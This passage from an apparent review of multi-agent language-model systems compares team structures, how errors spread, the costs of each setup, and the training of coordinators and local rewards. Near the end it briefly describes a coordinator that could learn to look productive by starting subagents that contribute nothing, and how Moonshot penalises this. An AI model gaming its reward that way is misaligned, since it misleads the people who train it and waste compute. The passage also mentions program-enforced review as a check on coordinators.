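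- **Workers under a coordinator.** One agent divides the task, hands out the parts, checks what comes back and combines it. The workers talk only to the coordinator.
- **Hybrid.** A coordinator runs the team, but the workers can also send each other some messages.

The paper's 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, combining these arrangements with six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts, tools and total budget the same, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives the average success rate of single agents on five of the benchmarks and the relative change for each kind of team.

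| Task | Single agent (%) | Independent | Peers | Coordinator | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% | +73.1% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% | – |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

The financial questions divide naturally into separate tasks. One worker can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator then combines the findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check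 an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

The type of task affected success far more than whether the team had a coordinator. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams of peers succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6% and teams with a coordinator 46.3%. Peers did better than coordinated teams on web research, office tasks and planning, and slightly worse on finance and software.

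Communication between agents also uses up the token budget. Coordinated teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so on an equal budget each of a team's turns gets about a quarter as many tokens. However, the budgets may have been matched less closely than the paper describes. It also reports that coordinated teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, which is hard to reconcile with equal budgets and nearly equal success rates.

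### How well the results predict other cases

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts success from properties of the language model, the task and the team. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on held-out configurations ($R^2 = 0.373$). A much simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, had an $R^2$ of 0.360, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little to the overall fit. The full model was better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But it was poor at predicting success rates on a benchmark it had never seen, and six benchmarks are a small basis for a general rule.

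Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On the two benchmarks for software and command-line tasks, this threshold held in 15 of 16 cases. They call it their most robust finding, but their model represents it as an interaction between single-agent success and team size, and that interaction was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test. A related term remained significant, but it shows only that configurations do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The threshold is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest.

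### What the error figures measure

The most striking numbers in the paper concern *error amplification*. For whole tasks, Kim and colleagues define it as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks solved, and a value above 1 means the team fails more often. They also use the tokens in each run's records to estimate a *trace-level* factor, which measures how much extra computation is caused by coordination failures.

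| Arrangement | Tasks solved (%) | Task-level ratio from these averages | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so no team can fail on more than 1.9 times as many. The paper puts this task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than its average success rates imply. The factor of 17.2 is measured at the trace level and does not mean that independent workers give 17 times as many wrong answers. The trace-level factor also did not help to predict success once the statistical model included the other measures.

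A third measure, the number of factual errors, is easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members could check each other's work made 22.7% fewer errors on average than single agents, while independent workers made 4.6% more. Coordinators were especially good at preventing omissions. Agents working alone failed to use information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for coordinated teams. Hybrid teams had the most trouble coordinating. They misread messages, duplicated assignments or lost track of each other's progress in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams with a coordinator alone.

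### The arithmetic of a second look

A simple calculation shows why checking matters. Suppose ten workers each handle one part of a task, each makes a mistake 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If a coordinator catches and corrects three quarters of the mistakes, each part is wrong only 1.25% of the time, and the chance falls to

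$$1 - 0.9875^{10} \approx 0.12.$$

A single agent doing all ten parts with the same error rate would also have a 40% chance of a mistake, so dividing the work does not create the risk. The improvement comes from the check, and a peer could check just as well.

Independent workers can also check each other by answering the same question and voting. If ten workers are each wrong 5% of the time, half or more of them would be wrong in only about 6 cases out of 100,000. Kim and colleagues' independent workers did not vote, so their poor results are not evidence against voting.

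Both calculations depend on the mistakes being independent, but agents that run on the same language model may well make the same ones. As with the three voting models, voting cannot correct mistakes that the agents share. A coordinator built on the same language model may also accept a shared mistake. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a preprint that compares agent teams to gene networks, proves limits on how much a second approval can reduce errors, taking such correlations into account.

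The coordinator can also ruin tasks itself, for example by misunderstanding the request. In the example above, the team would do better without a coordinator that ruined more than 32% of tasks. If the workers erred only 1% of the time, that threshold would fall to about 7%, because the coordinator would have fewer mistakes to catch. This may partly explain why coordination helps less as models improve.

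### Errors that spread through a coordinator

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied the opposite danger, that the team's structure spreads a mistake. They tracked a single false claim, such as the wrong version of a software package, as agents read and reused each other's messages. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or its conclusion would fail without it.

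Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$. Xie and colleagues model the next round as

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1 - s_i(t)\bigr)\left[1 - \prod_{j \in N(i)} \bigl(1 - \beta s_j(t)\bigr)\right],$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The number $\beta$ is the chance that reading the claim from one other agent leads to adopting it, and $\delta$ is the chance of dropping it again in any round. The product is the probability that none of the messages persuades the agent.

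When they fitted this model to real runs, $\beta$ was 0.67 for teams with a coordinator and 0.37 for peers. The recovery rate $\delta$ was zero with a coordinator and 0.025 among peers. The claim eventually reached every agent in the coordinated teams and 98.2% of the peers, so the peer arrangement slowed the spread but barely reduced its final reach. In a chain of stages, each message was more persuasive, with $\beta$ at 0.92, but the claim reached only 92% of the agents.

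With these values and a team of five, a coordinator delays a worker's mistake at first but spreads its own mistakes faster than any peer could. If the coordinator starts with the false claim, each worker has an 89% chance of adopting it within two rounds. If a worker starts with it, the coordinator must adopt it before the other workers can, and the chance for each of them is 45%. In a team of five peers, where one starts with the claim, the chance for each of the others is 73%.

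Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a small error to grow, $\beta\rho > \delta$, where $\rho$ (the spectral radius of the message network) measures how densely the agents are connected. For five peers $\rho$ is 4, and for a coordinator with four workers it is 2. Multiplying by the fitted values of $\beta$ gives 1.48 and 1.34, far above either recovery rate. Rearranging the team therefore does little in practice unless the agents also become more sceptical or better at correcting themselves.

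### When a coordinator works as a check

The difference between these results can be explained by what the coordinator does with a worker's report. In Kim and colleagues' teams, the coordinator cross-checked the workers' reasoning before combining it. In Xie and colleagues' runs, the fitted recovery rate was zero, so the coordinator mostly just passed on a claim, which the workers then treated as established.

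A coordinator is likely to be a useful check on workers' mistakes if it can test their work against something they did not write, such as a source document or the result of running the code. It becomes a shared point of failure when its own plan is wrong, because every worker accepts the plan and none sees enough of the task to object. Forwarding a worker's report without testing it is nearly as bad, because the other workers then receive one agent's guess with the coordinator's authority behind it.

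Writing every message in plain English doesn't fully remove hidden coupling between agents. An agent can rely on a false claim without repeating it, so an engineer who searches the messages for the claim may miss the agents whose conclusions depend on it. Xie and colleagues built a layer that records which earlier messages each claim came from and intervenes when an unsupported claim begins to spread. The layer prevented the final spread in at least 89% of runs without changing how the team was arranged.

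*ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a hybrid that puts part of the checking outside the coordinator's control. A coordinator assigns research tasks to up to 16 workers, which also share a message board. When a worker has nothing to do, the program that runs the team turns it into a reviewer. The program also sets minimum numbers of reviews, and the coordinator cannot send the final report until the program unlocks the tool for it. This prevents a coordinator that is confident in a wrong answer from skipping the review.

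### Larger budgets and stronger models

Kim and colleagues gave their systems an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial and used models released by 2025. Newer agents can work for hours or days, which lets them communicate far more.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested peer agents that had no assigned roles and communicated through a shared directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of peers succeeded as often as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. This comparison is demanding because it uses the best of all the independent agents' attempts. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol agents had to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits. Four agents working together reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four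 working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution.

When agents share findings as they work, one agent's discovery can save the others hours of searching. Independent agents cannot benefit from each other's discoveries until they have all finished. But Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computation is limited, or when there is no clear measure of progress. Limited computation helps to explain why peers gained so little in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and the need for a clear measure is a reason for caution about using peers on work that is hard to score.

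@IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* reports that Cohere tested coordinators in October 2026. Agents had to recreate 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not read. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average, and a leader with workers passed 61.8%. Cohere then told both to investigate and plan first, then write the code, then verify it. The single agent's score rose to 57.7% and the team's to 63.1%, so better instructions alone gave the single agent more than half of the team's original 9.7-point advantage. The teams also cost four to seven times as much as a single agent.

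In Cohere's experiments, the team scored 63.6% at a cost of $249 when the leader delegated only investigation and planning, and wrote and verified the code itself. When the leader delegated every stage, the team scored 63.2% at a cost of $510. Workers can explore separate parts of an unknown program in parallel, and each one adds information. Adding more than four workers to write the code slightly lowered the score, because each worker got a smaller fragment of the same plan. The financial and Minecraft tasks differed in much the same way, but here the difference is between stages of a single project.

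Cheaper workers can also be good enough. A team of sixteen investigators using GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, and a Sol leader scored 61.8% for $155. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Anthropic recommends a similar arrangement. With Claude Fable 5 planning and the smaller Sonnet 5 doing the work, a team reached 96% of Fable 5's own performance on a web research benchmark at 46% of the cost. Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator on a related benchmark. This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, which show that strong planners save money but don't compare them with weak planners leading strong workers.

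Anthropic also recommends an arrangement in which Sonnet 5 does the work and consults Fable 5, the stronger model, about once per task. Fable 5 gives advice but no orders. The pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance on a software benchmark at 63% of the cost.

Many products do not need multiple agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that, in comparisons across several companies, a single agent that loads instructions and tools as needed was often better, cheaper and faster than a coordinator with specialist subagents. Some companies had created a subagent for each department, so the system followed the organisation chart instead of the structure of the task. One company had about a dozen specialists in a customer service agent and struggled to make them sound consistent. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work, for conflicting instructions, or when one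 agent's context becomes too full. These findings are a vendor's observations of its customers, reported without detailed figures.

The context problem is the main reason Anthropic's research tool uses subagents. Anthropic explains that each subagent explores part of a question in a separate context and passes only the most important findings to the lead agent. One drawback of this design is that the lead agent cannot check details that the subagents leave out.

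### A thousand agents and one lead

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. The only structure the researchers imposed was a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. All the agents shared a database and a store of finished code.

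The team finished in 28.7 hours. The earlier proof had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. It used about three times as many output tokens and a specialised platform for dividing up the mathematics.

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how a team of AI agents organised its work on reconstructing a proof of Fermat's theorem. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up database tables for tasks, plans, notes and finished work. It assigned 16 or 17 agents to each group of statements. About 27 minutes into the run, it postponed 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard and moved nearly all the agents to ten others, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. Later, the helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and took them without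 waiting for the lead.

The lead assigned about 750 helpers to the hardest statement, which one agent had given a less than 1% chance of being finished in time. The helpers split it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. The team had begun as a strict hierarchy but had become a hybrid, in which the lead chose the priorities and the helpers divided the work among themselves.

Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. The proof checker Lean tests every step, so the team won't accept a false proof, however many agents believe it. The statements also make nearly perfect interfaces, because a helper can use a proved result without knowing its proof, much as Simon's watchmaker could build on a finished subassembly.

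But the experiment does not show how much the lead helped, because the new team also had a stronger model, many more agents and results from the earlier proof, and the researchers did not run a flat team for comparison. Flat teams can also make progress on large projects. Anthropic describes an early software prototype with no coordinator, in which each agent picks the next obvious problem and marks it as taken. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that more than 1,000 agents using Fable 5.2 wrote, tested and reviewed a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. These projects show that teams of this size can finish ambitious work, but not which arrangement works best.

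### Learning a local reward for each component

All these teams rely on instructions to direct each agent towards the overall goal. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains the components instead. It handles systems that mix language models, search tools and ordinary programs, where an engineer might want to improve a prompt in one place and a model's parameters in another. Running the whole system to test every change takes a lot of computation, so for each component Optimas learns a local reward that predicts which of the component's outputs will serve the system best.

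Suppose one component writes search queries, a second finds documents and a third answers the question. Optimas takes a question and samples two possible queries. It then runs the rest of the system several times with each. If the first query leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and the second 40% of the time, the first one is the preferred output. Many such pairs train a reward function $r$ to minimise

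$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the component's input, $y^+$ is the preferred output, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If $r$ scores the better query one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores the worse query one point higher, the loss is 1.31.

Optimas can then improve the query writer by raising $r$, with far fewer runs of the whole system. The learned reward is meant to rank outputs in the same order as the system's expected score, but it is an estimate and can be wrong, unlike a difference reward, which is calculated from the overall score. On new pairs, the learned rewards agreed with the system's score 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% for medical questions to 91% for writing code. A language model given 20 examples to judge from was right about half the time, no better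 than guessing.

The rewards become inaccurate when the system changes, because each one describes a component's value to a particular system. Suppose an engineer replaces the search tool with one that handles short queries well. The query that led to a correct answer 40% of the time might now do so 80% of the time, but the old reward still ranks it second. Upstream changes also cause problems, because later components start to receive inputs that their reward functions were not trained on. Optimas therefore collects a small number of new comparisons after each change and updates the rewards. It also tests every proposed change on the whole system and keeps it only if the overall score improves.

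Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems against several other ways of improving them.

| System | Before | Best other method | Optimas | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 14.3% |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 1.8% |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 22.1% |
| Questions needing several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 12.4% |
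| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 9.0% |

The reported gains for Optimas average 11.92%, but they do not all use the same baseline. The figure for product recommendation compares Optimas with the original system, although another method did better than the original. The figure for code leaves out the original system, which beat every method except Optimas. Comparing Optimas with the best alternative in each case gives an average gain of 10.6%. Optimas was still the only method that improved all five systems, and it used about as many full runs as the other methods.

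A local reward that is well aligned with the governing objective also reproduces that objective's faults. In one system, the overall score gave less credit to answers with extra words, so the learned local reward favoured short outputs, and the improved prompt then limited their length. Optimas changes one component at a time, so its guarantee, like Wolpert and Tumer's, does not cover improvements that need several components to change together.

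### Training the coordinator or its workers

Some developers train the coordinator itself. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model the most openly documented industrial example. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the model's coordinator to divide tasks among up to 100 subagents, which could take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. Kimi K2.6 raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

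Such a coordinator could learn to appear productive by starting many subagents that contribute nothing. Moonshot used a measure called Critical-Steps to distinguish real parallel progress from this extra activity and penalise the coordinator for the latter.

Training the coordinator and the workers together makes it hard to tell which of them caused a failure. If a sensible plan fails because a worker misreads a web page, the failure also counts against the plan, and the coordinator may abandon a good way of dividing the task. If the workers are also changing, the same plan can succeed at one point in training and fail at another. *Beyond Pipelines* describes researchers who trained only the planner for a similar reason. Fixed workers still make mistakes, but a change in the average result is more likely to come from the plan.

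The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) also describes subagents trained to serve a fixed main model. One search agent, for example, receives a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly using the documents the agent found, and 0 otherwise. Another learns from a score called Gain Beyond RAG, named after the standard method of retrieving documents for a model. This score resembles a difference reward with ordinary retrieval as the default choice.

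In both cases, the subagent has its own job, finding documents, but its reward comes from the governing objective. It learns to find documents that help this main model, including ones that compensate for the model's weaknesses. If a team later replaces the main model, the search agent may still look for documents that aren't useful to the new one.
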